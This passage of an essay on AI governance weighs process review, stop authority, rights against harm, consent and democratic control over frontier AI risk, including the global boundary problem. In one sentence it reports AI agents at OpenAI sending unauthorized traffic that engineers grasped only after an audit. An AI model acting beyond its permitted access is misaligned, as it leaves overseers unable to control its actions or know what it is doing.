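Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before a company acts on a decision, it record who challenged the decision and what their objections were. A later review would judge how the company decided rather than how things turned out. Companies judged by outcomes might avoid decisions that could turn out badly, much as a surgeon can keep the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

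Review is useful when people disagree about the risk of recoverable harms, because they will gradually learn from experience whose estimates were better. It is useless after an extinction, and it can't undo the release of a model's weights. It can also be slow. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from the agents in May, but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

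### The case against measuring

Some critics would say that measuring stakes is misplaced effort, because what matters is who has the authority to stop a dangerous decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can say no, rather than how fast is too fast. They want identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while there is still time, and who must answer for failing to do so. They compare this to a rocket launch, where the controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch, without anyone having to calculate a stake.

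Assigning responsibility has a practical advantage, since a company could name the person responsible for a training run within a week but might argue for years about whose stake in it was largest. A power to stop also suits decisions that can't be reversed, but it is not neutral between people's interests. Stopping a launch protects a healthy person from its risks but doesn't help a patient who will die during the delay. Someone still has to decide when a refusal is justified, which involves weighing what different people stand to gain and lose.

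A right against serious harm, like the one that would protect the Bolivians from polluted air, also avoids adding up stakes or comparing them between people. But it can't forbid every risk, or nobody could drive a car or fly a plane over a town. Courts or legislators would have to decide how large a risk is too large. To apply that limit to frontier AI, they would need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which is disputed.

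Consent works well for effects that each person can accept or refuse separately, such as sharing their medical records with a chatbot. For a risk that affects everyone at once, Haggstrom would settle for the consent of a solid majority, but that amounts to an equal vote. The voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to. Anthropic allows itself to remove trade secrets and security details from its public reports, sometimes for good reasons, so outsiders may have to rely on reviewers who have seen the full reports.

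The most familiar alternative is ordinary democratic authority. An elected legislature could ban certain training runs, license others and set the acceptable level of risk, with one vote per citizen. Its members could reach a decision even if they disagreed about the probability of catastrophe and about what makes a life go well. *The Right to AI* goes further, arguing that everyone AI affects should help set its goals and risk limits, again without measuring anyone's stake. It ranks forms of participation in four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. In the next, a company takes some of their feedback but keeps control. Most people's influence over the four decisions doesn't go beyond these two tiers.

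National democracy would be a large improvement on those two tiers, but it has its own boundary problem. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. If Congress decided whether a company in California could take a risk with everyone's life, the other 96 percent would have no vote. A critic who objects to this has to compare people's stakes, but needs only the modest claim that a person in Kenya has about as much to lose from extinction as a person in California.
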